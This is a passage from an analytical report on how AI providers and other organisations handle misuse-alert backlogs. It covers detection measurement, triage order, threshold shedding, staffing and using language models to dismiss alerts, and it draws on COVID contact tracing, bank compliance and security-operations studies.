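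Neither correction helps with misuse that both detectors are certain to miss. For example, a fraudster might use the model only to write letters that the classifier cannot recognize as fraudulent. Other users would not report the account either, because they would never see it.

### Planting test cases

An AI provider can measure how often its reviewers notice misuse by having staff open accounts that imitate known misuse, without telling the reviewers. Airports test their screeners in a similar way. Security software sometimes inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray picture of a passenger's bag, and the screener is told afterwards that it was a test. The airport learns from these tests how often screeners notice.

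Suppose staff run 100 such accounts a month. In a normal month the classifier flags 80 and reviewers confirm 78 of those within a week. In a surge month the classifier again flags 80, but reviewers confirm only 45 within a week. The classifier is working as before, so the loss must be in review. If the classifier had flagged only 50, an engineer would look for a change in it, such as a higher threshold.

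With 100 tests, the results vary by eight to ten percentage points by chance. A fall from 78% to 45% is clearly real, but a fall from 78% to 72% might not be. The tests add very little work for the example's reviewers, who handle 36,000 alerts a month.

The method works only if the tests resemble real misuse. Staff will probably write them from cases the provider has already caught, so the results are likely to overstate how much misuse the system detects. The operator of the chikungunya platform hid behind a service that stored no data, and a test built from old prompts would not have reproduced that. If attackers change their methods during a surge, the system can miss the new methods while still detecting the old ones.

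Reviewers may also learn to recognize the tests, for example because the accounts have no payment history. And tests can improve the performance they are supposed to measure. People miss more targets in laboratory search tasks when targets are rare, so adding a few test cases may keep reviewers alert.

Referral to outside bodies is the hardest stage to test. Unless the outside body agrees to take part, staff must withdraw a test case before it reaches NCMEC or the police, so that it doesn't add to the false reports they already receive. The provider cannot use real abuse material in tests. It can add the digital fingerprint of a harmless image to the list of known abuse material and upload that image, but this tests only the matching software and the steps after it.

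### Reviewing a random sample

The method with the fewest assumptions is to have people read a random sample of the traffic that the classifier did not flag, much as the REACT-1 survey tested random samples of people in England for COVID-19. If reviewers have access to stored conversations, the method assumes only that they recognize misuse when they see it.

Reviewing a sample of unflagged accounts takes a lot of time. If one unflagged account in 10,000 is misusing the service, finding ten cases takes about 100,000 reviews. At six minutes each, that is 10,000 hours, or 83 days' work for the whole team in the example. Ten cases also give only a rough estimate, because a sample could easily contain ten when the average for samples of that size is anywhere from five to 18.

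Sampling more heavily near the classifier's threshold helps reviewers find missed cases with fewer reviews. At a rate of one in 10,000, a million unflagged accounts contain 100 missed cases. Suppose 60 of them are among the 10,000 accounts that scored just below the threshold. If reviewers read 2,000 of those accounts, they find about 12 cases. Because they read one account in five, each case counts as five, which gives the correct total of 60. Finding 12 cases in a uniform sample would take about 120,000 reviews.

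The remaining 40 cases are scattered among 990,000 accounts with low scores. If reviewers read 10,000 of these, they will most likely find nothing. They can then say with 95% confidence only that this group contains fewer than about 300 missed cases. Heavier sampling near the threshold therefore gives a good estimate of missed cases that scored just below it, but reviewers learn little from it about new kinds of misuse that the classifier does not recognize at all.

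Sampling the backlog takes much less review time, because a far larger share of its alerts are true. In the earlier example, 6,000 alerts were waiting at the end of a ten-day misuse surge. Reviewing 200 of them at random would take 20 hours, less than a fifth of the provider's daily review time, and would turn up about 89 true cases. That implies roughly 2,700 true cases in the whole backlog, give or take about 400.

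A team with a long queue will be tempted to stop sampling and work on the queue instead. In the example, 20 hours of ordinary review would clear 200 more alerts, only 3% of the backlog, and the provider would lose its estimate of what the rest contains.

### Correcting recent counts for delay

Some incidents from the past few weeks have not been counted yet, so recent totals are too low. Statisticians correct them with a reporting triangle, a table showing how many incidents from each week the provider knew about after one week, two weeks and so on. In this invented example, every incident the provider ever confirms is counted within four weeks.

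| Week of incident | Known within 1 week | Within 2 weeks | Within 3 weeks | Within 4 weeks | Estimated final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 128 | 152 | 160 | 160 |
| Second | 90 | 144 | 171 | | 171 / 0.95 = 180 |
| Third | 110 | 176 | | | 176 / 0.80 = 220 |
| Fourth | 100 | | | | 100 / 0.50 = 200 |

The first week's count is complete at 160 incidents, of which half had arrived within one week, 80% within two and 95% within three. Dividing the later weeks' totals of 171, 176 and 100 by 95%, 80% and 50% respectively gives estimated final counts of 180, 220 and 200. A manager who looked only at the uncorrected totals might conclude that misuse had just fallen sharply. With real data, an analyst would average the shares over many past weeks.

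The correction assumes that reports arrive at the usual speed, but a backlog slows them down. If overloaded reviewers now count only a quarter of incidents within a week, the 100 reports from the fourth week imply 400 incidents, not 200. The analyst would report a small drop from 220 to 200 in a week when incidents nearly doubled.

The slowdown becomes visible in the triangle only after a delay. If an analyst estimates 200 incidents and expects to know of 160 by the end of the second week, a much higher count shows that the first estimate was wrong. Review logs can give an earlier warning. If reviewers used to open 90% of alerts within a week and now open 45%, the share of incidents that become known within a week has probably halved too.

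Discarding old alerts also breaks the method, because the incidents in them are never counted and the analyst may mistake their absence for a fall in misuse. Even a perfect correction covers only the incidents that somebody eventually confirms. If the final count is 400 and only 20% of incidents are ever confirmed, there were 2,000 incidents.

### England's lost test records

In autumn 2020, Public Health England lost track of thousands of positive COVID-19 tests because it passed on laboratory results in an old Excel format that holds at most 65,536 rows. As testing grew, some files went over the limit, and the records that did not fit reached neither the official count nor the contact tracers. Staff discovered the problem on the night of October 2. By then, 15,841 cases from the previous eight days were missing, or 15% to 20% of all cases in that period.

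The reported figures had not looked alarming, averaging 4,853 a day in the week before the discovery. They jumped to 10,436 and then 21,140 as staff added the missing cases, and averaged 11,814 a day over the following week.

Patients got their own results on time, so only the tracing of their contacts was late. Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, used this accident to measure the effect of the delay. They had saved daily versions of the public data, which included the dates of each swab and report, so they could work out how many cases each of 315 districts had lost. Some districts lost far more than others, apparently by chance, and those districts later had more infections and deaths.

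Fetzer and Graeber linked the lost records to 127,000 to 185,000 extra infections and 1,500 to 2,050 extra deaths. They warned against taking these figures at face value, because infections spread between districts and do not grow linearly. The published version, *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2021), associated timely tracing with 63% fewer subsequent infections and 66% fewer deaths over six weeks.

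Even the lowest estimate amounts to eight infections for each lost record and one death for every ten lost records, which is a lot for a delay of a few days. *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023) followed individual patients and found much less harm. It compared 15,285 patients whose records had gone missing with 43,742 others from about the same days.

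Tracers typically finished with the delayed patients six days after the test, instead of three. They reached 51% of the delayed patients' contacts, compared with 58% in the other group. The people most at risk from the delay were those who later met an infected contact. Of these, 5.8% caught the virus in the delayed group and 5.7% in the other. The difference was larger outside the household, at 7.9% compared with 5.9%. Hospital admission rates were 3.4% and 3.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and there were too few deaths to compare.

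Findlater and colleagues suggest that the delay did so little because tracing was slow even when it worked, most contacts lived with the patient, and some patients probably warned people themselves. They also think comparing districts may overstate the harm, because infections were already rising faster in some regions. Their own method may understate it, because it includes only contacts whom patients named and so would miss a stranger infected on a bus.

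The three-day delay is well documented, but later reviews have not settled the dispute over the deaths attributed to it. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK* includes one natural experiment on the tracing failure. The review rates this study as high quality, finds no sign of an effect in it, and calls the evidence on contact tracing as a whole inconclusive. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing to Reduce Transmission of Infectious Diseases* reports both sets of findings side by side.

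An AI provider also passes alerts between several programs, any of which may have a limit that nobody has tested. Comparing the number of records sent with the number received would have exposed the English loss on its first day. A provider that records the date of each incident and the date of its report, and keeps old versions of the data, can reconstruct a delay afterwards, as Fetzer and Graeber did.

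### What legal deadlines reveal about delay

New AI laws require companies to report some incidents within days, but the deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, not when it happens.

| Rule | Covers | Deadline | Counted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Awareness of the incident |
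| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents with general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents with frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery |
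| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents with frontier models | 72 hours | The developer's determination that an incident occurred |

The deadlines in Article 73 will matter little for some time. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The amended act, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets a company send an incomplete first report and finish it later, which should help if the company is short of staff.

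Chatbot providers are more likely to fall under a separate duty. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to tell the EU's AI Office about serious incidents, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains. The deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Companies that sign it also promise an update at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

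California's law covers much less. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes critical safety incidents as deaths or injuries from misuse of a model's weights or loss of control over the model, and harm from catastrophic risks. A surge of ordinary fraud through a chatbot would probably produce no reports under this law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

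Suppose someone uses a model in a serious cyberattack on March 1. The classifier flags the account that day, but the alert waits in a backlog until April 10, when a reviewer opens it and sees what happened. The provider reports the attack on April 14, which meets the code's five-day deadline even though 44 days have passed since the attack. If the backlog had been twice as long, the provider would still have reported on time. A regulator might argue that the provider became aware on March 1, when the classifier flagged the account, but the deadline rules do not specify whether an unread alert counts as awareness.

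The AI Office can see such delays because the code requires reports to include the incident's start and end dates, or the best approximation. Comparing the start date with the date of the report gives the total delay of 44 days. The code does not require the date of the first alert, so the AI Office could not tell from the dates alone whether the classifier had missed the attack for 40 days or the reviewers had left it in the queue.

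Counting reports will not reliably reveal a surge either, because the code allows a company to include several similar incidents in the report on the first one. This saves work for both sides when incidents multiply, but a single report may cover one attack or dozens.

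## Deciding what to review first and what to leave unreviewed

When alerts outnumber the reviews that a team has time for, some of them go unread. The order of work determines which ones.

### Oldest first or newest first

Reviewing the oldest alert first seems fair and works well when reviewers will soon clear the queue, but in a lasting overload they spend all their time on alerts that have already waited for days. In *Quantifying the impact of contact tracing interview prioritisation strategies on disease transmission*, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2025) modeled this problem for COVID-19 contact tracers in New South Wales. An average of 20 new cases arrived each day, and the tracers had time for 4, 10 or 16 interviews a day, depending on the scenario. They gave up on anyone they had not reached within five days, because an interview that late prevents few infections.

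The number of missed interviews depended on capacity, not on the order. With time for ten interviews a day, tracers miss about half the cases whichever they take first. If they start with the oldest, the queue fills until cases start to expire, so most of the people they reach have waited for days. Starting with the newest lets them reach just as many people much sooner. People in the model passed on the virus an average of 4.7 days after catching it, so a few days mattered a great deal, and newest first reduced transmission more than oldest first or a random order did.

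In 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gave overloaded US health departments similar advice. It told them to start with people diagnosed with COVID-19 in the past six days, according to NACCHO, the association of county and city health officials. The CDC's guidance, *Prioritizing Case Investigations and Contact Tracing for COVID-19 in High Burden Jurisdictions* (2020), advised against pursuing cases more than 14 days after the test, except in unusual circumstances.

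Many health departments needed such a rule. *COVID-19 Case Investigation and Contact Tracing Efforts from Health Departments* covers 56 departments in the summer of 2020. Investigators in the four departments with more than 130 cases per investigator interviewed fewer than 30% of patients within a day. The four departments that interviewed over 90% within a day had fewer than 30 cases per investigator.

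Whether reviewers should take the newest alerts first depends on when the harm happens. An alert about an attack planned for tonight is of little use next week. But a fraud ring that runs until someone bans it may do as much harm in its fifth week as in its first, so an old alert about it is worth as much as a new one if its accounts are still active. Sorting alerts by the account's latest activity, not the alert's date, would suit both cases.

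Reviewing the newest alerts first also has a weakness that misusers, unlike a virus, can exploit. In a lasting overload, reviewers will probably never open an alert they miss on its first day, so the misuser behind it is safe from review until their accounts trigger another.

### Most severe first

Many teams sort by severity, as Microsoft's SharePoint team did with its security flaws. Suppose the example provider gets 1,800 alerts a day during its misuse surge and has time to review 1,200. Its software grades 1,200 of the alerts as severe, of which half are true, and the other 600 as moderate, of which a third are true.

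If reviewers always take severe alerts first, they never reach a moderate one. After ten days, 6,000 moderate alerts are waiting, about 2,000 of them true. The provider can make sure some moderate alerts are reviewed by reserving a tenth of its reviewers' time for them, or 120 reviews a day.

| Rule | Severe alerts reviewed | Moderate alerts reviewed | Severe cases caught | Moderate cases caught |
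|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe first | 1,200 | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| A tenth reserved, severe alerts skipped at random | 1,080 | 120 | 540 | 40 |
| A tenth reserved, lowest-scoring severe alerts skipped | 1,080 | 120 | 570 | 40 |

(The last row assumes that a quarter of the 120 lowest-scoring severe alerts are true.)

When 600 moderate alerts arrive each day and reviewers can check only 120, they should draw the 120 at random from that day's alerts, so that each has a one-in-five chance of review. If they took the oldest first, the wait would keep growing, because the backlog would grow by 480 alerts a day.

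The reserve takes review time away from 30 to 60 severe cases a day, which is a large loss if the grades are accurate. But the software may grade some severe cases too low, and the reserved reviews can find them. They also make it riskier for a misuser to learn what counts as severe and stay just below it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on network security, describes how analysts who face a steady stream of low-value alerts start to skim by severity and suppress whole classes of alerts, which leaves blind spots for skilled attackers.

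A company may also not follow its own severity order. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood et al., 2026) examined 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022 and found that about 80% of the hateful ones were still online five months later. Violent hate was no more likely to have disappeared than other hate, and widely seen tweets were no more likely to have done so than obscure ones. Because hateful tweets are rare, the study could have detected only large differences. An AI provider can run a similar check by comparing how long its confirmed severe and moderate cases waited for review.

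### Expected harm prevented per minute

A severe alert may be almost certainly false, or take an hour to investigate. A better measure of priority includes both:

priority = probability that the alert is true × harm that review would prevent if it is / minutes of review.

The harm in this invented example is in arbitrary points.

| Alert | Chance it is true | Harm prevented if true | Minutes of review | Expected harm prevented per minute |
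|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible weapons research | 5% | 1,000 | 60 | 0.83 |
| Possible fraud ring | 60% | 40 | 12 | 2.0 |
| Possible spam account | 90% | 2 | 2 | 0.9 |

This formula puts the weapons alert last, although a team that sorts by severity would start with it. If the harm were 3,000 points instead of 1,000, the formula would put the alert first. Nobody can estimate the harm of a possible catastrophe to within a factor of three, so a provider would probably do better to give such alerts their own reviewers.

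Dividing by review time also delays every kind of case that is slow to judge. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) gives the example of comments about an ethnic minority in a foreign country, which take reviewers longer than domestic content. Under a strict ranking, people in such groups could wait longest for protection.

*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* compares simpler rules that social media platforms use to rank posts for review. LinkedIn has ranked posts by the probability that they violate its content policies. Meta has multiplied this probability by the post's recent views. Another rule multiplies it by the number of views the post will probably still receive.

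All of these rules can waste reviews on posts that are about to fade. In each period of the paper's example, one text post and one video arrive, and reviewers can handle one item. A text post does 2 points of harm in each of five periods, or 10 in total. A video does 3 points in its first period. Half of the videos then do no more harm, while the other half go viral and do 6 points in each of the next four periods. Videos average 15 points of harm, so reviewers who rank by expected harm always choose the new video and never reach a text post. Together, the unreviewed text posts do 10 points of harm per period.

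If reviewers instead let each video wait one period and review it only if it goes viral, they are free to review a text post in half of the periods, on average. The harm per period is then 3 points from videos and 5 from text posts, or 8 in total.

The paper turns this idea into a ranking rule and tests it on the view counts of 14,041 YouTube videos, with reviewers able to check 1% to 20% of what arrives. To prevent the same harm, the new rule needed 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours than the rules based on views. The researchers assigned the probability of a violation at random, so the savings on a real platform may differ. An AI provider could let an alert wait for more evidence only if little harm occurs in the first few hours.

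### Ranked lists in practice

A classifier that is too inaccurate to remove posts by itself can still be good at ranking them. Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold at which a classifier caught most hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless ones. But about half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. About one in 22 tweets in that group was hateful, compared with one in 345 overall.

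But ranking did not make up for a shortage of reviewers. In a simulation with Twitter's reported number of moderators, reviewing tweets in order of score and early engagement prevented only 24.5% of engagement with hate. The researchers estimate that preventing 80% of engagement with hate in English tweets would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue.

Reviewers may also give up on a system that produces too many alerts. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley et al., 2025) describes this happening at Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University that checks up to five million data points a day for outbreaks and data errors. Its software raised tens of thousands of alerts a day. Reviewers abandoned the alerts and inspected the data by hand, guided by intuition and the news, and they missed important events, especially in smaller regions.

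The threshold was part of the problem because every alert above it looked equally urgent. On days with few interesting alerts, reviewers also could not tell whether little was happening in the country or the threshold was set wrong. Delphi replaced the alerts with a list that ranks data by how far they depart from expectations. Reviewers start at the top and stop when the entries no longer seem worth their time.

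With the new system, reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as they had by hand, and they recorded up to 49 in a session instead of one or two. They were also five or six times as fast with the full system as with a bare ranked list, so some of this gain came from maps, filters and better charts. The evaluation lasted three months and involved only three reviewers. It measured how many events they recorded, not what share of the real events they found.

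### A simulated company under overload

Canale tested how well ranking works as the load grows. The November 2026 simulation models a technology company with 200 people, 343 devices and 35 kinds of logs, which record about 415,000 events a day. Canale added 26 types of attack, such as stolen sessions and bulk copying of data, and harmless activity that resembles them, such as nightly backups.

The software gives each suspicious event a weight and combines the weights for each person or machine. An event gets less weight if the rule that flagged it fires often. If *s* is the event's score and *f* is the number of times its rule fires in a day, the weight is *s* / (1 + *f*/10). An event with a score of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.67 if its rule fires twice a day, but only 0.08 if it fires 90 times. Two weights *a* and *b* combine to 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), so weights of 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.7, which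 is enough for an alert.

Security teams call this approach risk-based alerting. Evidence for it has mostly been anecdotal, and *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) warns that teams adopting it could miss more true alerts.

In Canale's main test, recall fell from 0.62 to 0.32 when the number of people and the traffic grew tenfold. Recall here is the share of attacks that analysts find within their limit of ten false positives a day. The computation needed per event stayed flat, but analysts had to find each attack among ten times as much noise. Because the limit stayed at ten false positives, the result applies to a company that grows tenfold without enlarging its security team.

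Discounting common signals is especially dangerous in a surge. When the simulated company installed 300 new harmless programs a day, the software learned to ignore new programs, and its recall for attacks that used a new malicious program fell from 0.70 to 0.05. A wave of real misuse could have the same effect, because the formula depends on how often a rule fires, not how often it is right.

Canale also overloaded the detection software by replaying the logs faster than the software could process them. Once events had to wait more than a minute, the software followed one of three policies: queuing everything, dropping events as they arrived, or dropping only performance logs, which made up 14% of events and did not measurably improve detection. The delays in the table are for the slowest 1% of detections and are measured in the simulated company's time.

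| Replay speed | Queue everything | Drop events | Shed performance logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000× | recall 0.70, delay 10 seconds | recall 0.70, 0.2% dropped | recall 0.70, delay 18 seconds |
| 30,000× | recall 0.70, delay 4.7 hours | recall 0.69, 25% dropped | recall 0.69, delay 3.8 hours |
| 100,000× | recall 0.70, delay 85 hours | recall 0.43, 72% dropped | recall 0.69, delay 62 hours |
| 300,000× | recall 0.70, delay 315 hours | recall 0.26, 92% dropped | recall 0.69, delay 255 hours |

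Queueing events lost no attacks but delayed the detection of some by days. Dropping events kept the delay to about a minute, and recall fell little until most events were gone, probably because many attacks left several traces. The same should hold for misuse. If a misuser triggers five alerts and reviewers discard 72% of alerts at random, they still have an 81% chance of opening at least one of the five.

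Dropping the performance logs preserved recall but did not keep detection timely. At 100,000 times normal speed, the software had to drop 72% of events to keep up, and leaving out the performance logs removed only 14%. A provider that plans to drop alerts during a surge needs to know beforehand which ones it can do without, and how many. Canale had run the detectors with and without the performance logs, and so knew they were expendable.

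These figures come from simulated network attacks, with three runs at each setting, so the exact numbers don't carry over to AI misuse. The simulation also overstates how well the software works. The software found 93% of attacks of the types Canale had tuned its rules for, but only 26% of attacks of types Canale wrote later. On a real log of computer logins, Canale's detectors found the hired attackers' activity only once while keeping false positives to a reasonable number.

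### Raising the threshold is also shedding

Canale advises teams that drop events to say so in the alert stream. A provider that raises its classifier's threshold leaves no such record. If the example provider raises the threshold until its 1,800 alerts a day fall to 1,200, the backlog stops growing and the coverage ratio returns to 1. But if a third of the 600 lost alerts were true positives, the classifier's sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 60%.

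Raising the threshold may still be the right decision. Reviewers now catch 600 of 1,000 misusers, compared with 533 if they chose at random from the full queue, because the higher threshold removes the least suspicious alerts. But those alerts no longer appear anywhere, whereas if the classifier had raised them and no one had read them, someone could still count them in the backlog.

American banks have to report suspicious transactions. From at least 2009 until 2014, U.S. Bank hid its shortage of staff by limiting how many alerts its monitoring software could produce each month, according to *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The limit let the bank manage with about 30 investigators. One employee noted that the number of alerts they worked on increasingly depended "solely on staffing levels".

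The bank's staff regularly reviewed a sample of transactions just below the cutoff. In November 2011, they concluded that, on average, half the transactions in the past year's samples had led to a suspicious activity report. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the sampling in April 2012.

A later review of transactions from only part of the period led to more than 2,000 late reports, covering over $700 million. Of these, 1,528 reports covering $318 million were late because the bank had suppressed alerts. A report records a suspicion, not a proven crime, so these figures don't measure how much crime the bank missed. They do show that many alerts below the cutoff were worth investigating, and that the bank had known this.

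The CDC's 14-day limit on contact tracing also shed cases, but the rule was published, and health departments had a record of the cases they left out. An AI provider can keep a similar record by logging every item that would have raised an alert under the old threshold, along with its score and the date the threshold changed. Alerts that software closes automatically need logging too, because the language models that Canale tried for this task closed some real attacks.

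Reviewers can then sample the shed items the same way they would sample a backlog. In the example, reviewing 30 a day would take three hours, or 2.5% of their time. If the share of true alerts in the sample rises, the provider is shedding too much.

### Grouping duplicates and campaigns

Reviewers have to leave fewer items unreviewed if they can judge repeated items once. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, companies sent the clearinghouse 29.4 million images in 2025, of which 48% were unique, and 26.3 million videos, of which 28% were unique. A reviewer who viewed each unique file once would have viewed about 38% of the total. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in the past 20 years.

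NCMEC's staff label an image once, and hash matching then recognizes later copies. This leaves staff more time for new images, which are more likely to show a child who is still in danger. In 2025, NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 urgent reports to the police, or about one in 400 of the 21.3 million reports it received. A match identifies only the image, so someone still has to consider who uploaded it and whether that person has access to a child.

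AI misuse is harder to group because misusers can reword a prompt as often as they like. The choice of what to group by also matters. Canale's software opened one file per person or machine, so its most sensitive method spread a single attack across an average of 4.3 files. A provider that groups alerts by account would similarly give reviewers 29 files on an operator with 29 accounts. Grouping too broadly can hide important events, as happened when Delphi batched its alerts, mostly by type of data, before it switched to ranking.

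Past decisions about an account can also keep reviewers from seeing new activity on it. At U.S. Bank, an account that had triggered an alert could not trigger another from the same monitoring system for 90 days, however suspicious it became. According to FinCEN, a limited review of three of the bank's detection rules found that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. A safer design adds new alerts to the existing file and moves the file up the queue if the activity grows or changes.

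Grouping also changes the statistics. NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, after it began letting companies bundle reports about the same viral material. Testifying for NCMEC before a US Senate committee, Coffren (2025) put the decrease at seven million after accounting for bundling, so more than half of the apparent drop came from the new way of counting. A provider that starts grouping alerts during a surge could easily mistake the lower count for the end of the surge, unless it keeps counting the individual accounts and incidents in each group.

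## Adding review capacity with people, language models and cheap filters

A provider can try to get through more alerts instead of choosing which to leave unread. It can assign more people to the queue, let a language model dismiss some alerts, or improve the filters that decide what enters the queue. Existing reviewers can start working overtime the same day, but a new reviewer may be of little use for months.

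### More people

The example provider keeps five reviewers on duty around the clock, which takes about 21 full-time staff. During the tenfold surge in misuse, it needs another 60 hours of review a day, or about 11 more full-time staff. Suppose it starts hiring on the first day of the surge and needs three months to find and train the new reviewers.

If the surge lasts ten days, the existing team clears the backlog by day 60, a month before the new reviewers are ready. If the surge continues, 54,000 alerts are waiting when they start. The eleven new reviewers can review about 630 alerts a day, only 30 more than the daily shortfall, so they stop the backlog from growing but would need five years to clear it. Training them also reduces the existing team's output by about 80 alerts a day, if each trainee takes an hour of an experienced reviewer's time per working day. Hiring therefore suits lasting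 growth in alerts, and a provider has to start well before the backlog makes the need obvious.

Borrowed staff arrive sooner. Cybersecurity firms that investigate break-ins had to rely on them in October 2026, when hackers with AI tools attacked so many companies that the industry calls the month "Black October". Like AI misuse monitoring, these firms' work depends on skilled people who handle one case at a time. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) carries a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms. On October 29 alone, the Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June.

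Sabin (2026) reports in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* that Palo Alto Networks, a large American security company, moved employees from other projects to investigations. The company could get little outside help because its subcontractors were already at full capacity. AI providers that hire outside moderators could have the same problem if a wave of misuse hits several of them at once and they all call the same contractors.

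Cases also took more work. Sabin reports that investigations one consultant used to handle now needed teams of five to 20 people. At the security firm Sophos, the number of incidents in October was the same as a year earlier, but billable hours rose by 23%. A coverage ratio calculated from incidents alone would not have shown this increase.

Most firms in the survey reported large increases in incidents, many between 30% and 100%. Huntress, however, had no more incidents than a year before, and Rapid7 had 41% more but no increase in severe ones. These companies sell protection against hackers, so they have some incentive to exaggerate, although turning away paying customers is fairly convincing evidence of a shortage.

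Overtime is the fastest source of extra hours and probably the least sustainable. The head of Palo Alto's investigators told Sabin that earlier surges had followed particular attacks, whereas this one was "a continuous grind that increases". Some in the industry expect it to last 12 to 18 months. Recruitment won't bring quick relief, because in September the security workforce was already growing too slowly to keep up with attacks, according to *Rising threats and under-resourcing for cybersecurity is taking a toll* (Kelly, 2026).

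Fatigue can cancel out the benefit of longer hours. Reviewers who work 25% longer may open 25% more alerts, but if fatigue makes them overlook a fifth of the cases they would otherwise have recognized, they catch only as many as before (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). None of the security firms published how many cases their exhausted investigators missed, so it is unclear whether longer hours led any of them to catch fewer cases.

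### Rare cases are easier to miss

Reviewers' accuracy also depends on what share of alerts are true. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people got used to answering "no" and gave up the search sooner. Some of the misses were hasty answers. In a 2007 experiment by Fleck and Mitroff, people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last response, which suggests that misuse reviewers should be able to reopen an alert they have just dismissed.

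In the example, true cases make up 7% of alerts on a normal day, 44% in a misuse surge and 0.8% in a surge of ordinary use. Suppose reviewers overlook 20% of the true alerts they open on the normal day, 10% in the misuse surge and 30% in the surge of ordinary use. They then catch 64 of 100 misusers on the normal day, 480 of 1,000 in the misuse surge and about seven of 100 in the surge of ordinary use. The share of misusers caught falls by a quarter between the normal day and the misuse surge (from 64% to 48%), whereas it fell by a third when reviewers never made mistakes.

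A surge of real misuse may therefore make reviewers more accurate just when they are short of time, while a flood of false alarms makes them less accurate. That loss of accuracy would hurt reviewers like those at Armadin, a security firm whose staff spent days in October sorting through hundreds of supposed attack tools, many of which did not work. The effect may be weaker in misuse monitoring than in the laboratory, because reviewers spend minutes on an account, whereas looking at a picture takes seconds.

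### Language models that dismiss alerts

A language model doesn't have to be recruited, and it can take on a surge of alerts within hours if someone has already tested it. In Canale's simulated company, two of Google's Gemini models took 0.9 to 6.1 seconds and cost $0.0008 to $0.009 per alert. At the higher price, checking all 10,800 alerts from the example provider's worst day would cost less than $100, compared with $43,200 for people paid $40 an hour.

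The models cut false positives by 90%, from about 33 a day to about three. Each model received an alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background on the people and machines involved. It could close the alert if it was at least 70% confident that nothing was wrong.

The models also removed real attacks from the analysts' queue. Of the 39 attacks the detection software had found, the smaller model closed every alert about 17 (44%), and the larger one, Gemini 4, did the same for 12 (31%). Meanwhile, precision rose from 57% to 88%, so an analyst would have seen a shorter queue with a larger share of real alerts and no sign of the missing attacks.

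Whether this trade is worth making depends on the surge. The table applies Canale's error rates to the example provider, assuming the model closes 90% of false alerts and 31% to 44% of true ones. The "closes alerts" column assumes that no one rechecks a closed alert. In the last column, reviewers use the model only to sort the queue. They start with the alerts it would have kept open, then spend any remaining time on a random selection of the others.

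| Situation | Misusers | Caught without the model | Caught if the model closes alerts | Caught if the model sorts alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 100 | 80 | 45–55 | 80 |
| Misuse up tenfold | 1,000 | 533 | 448–552 | 631–670 |
| Ordinary use up tenfold | 100 | 10 | 45–55 | 45–56 |
| Both up tenfold | 1,000 | 89 | 371–427 | 371–427 |

A model that loses a third of the true cases is still far better than picking alerts at random from a queue of mostly false ones. On a normal day it does only harm, because reviewers could have read everything. Using it to sort is never worse than letting it close alerts, but this saves no staff time, so a manager who brought in the model to cut costs may be tempted to let it close them. (Canale's rates are for attacks on a company, several of which set off more than one alert, so they are only a rough guide to misuse.)

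Canale then limited what the model could decide. Fixed rules sent rare, severe signals and all high-risk alerts straight to analysts. Gemini 4 reviewed the remaining alerts and could close one only if it was at least 90% confident that the alert was harmless.

In three simulated runs, the software detected 127 attacks. The rules sent 102 of these to analysts regardless of the model's output, so only the other 25 depended on Gemini 4. It erased none of those 25 and cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new runs, it erased four of the 23 attacks that depended on it. Across all six runs, it erased four of 48, or 8%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 20%.

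Only part of this improvement came from the rules. In one run, Gemini 4 kept 37% of attacks when it received alerts from simpler detection software, and 67% when the software also linked evidence across people and machines. The linking raised several alerts about the same attack, which gave the model several chances to catch it. In the first three runs, the model wrongly closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but it kept at least one other alert for each of those attacks. If a misuser triggered only one alert, the model would not get a second chance to detect the misuse.

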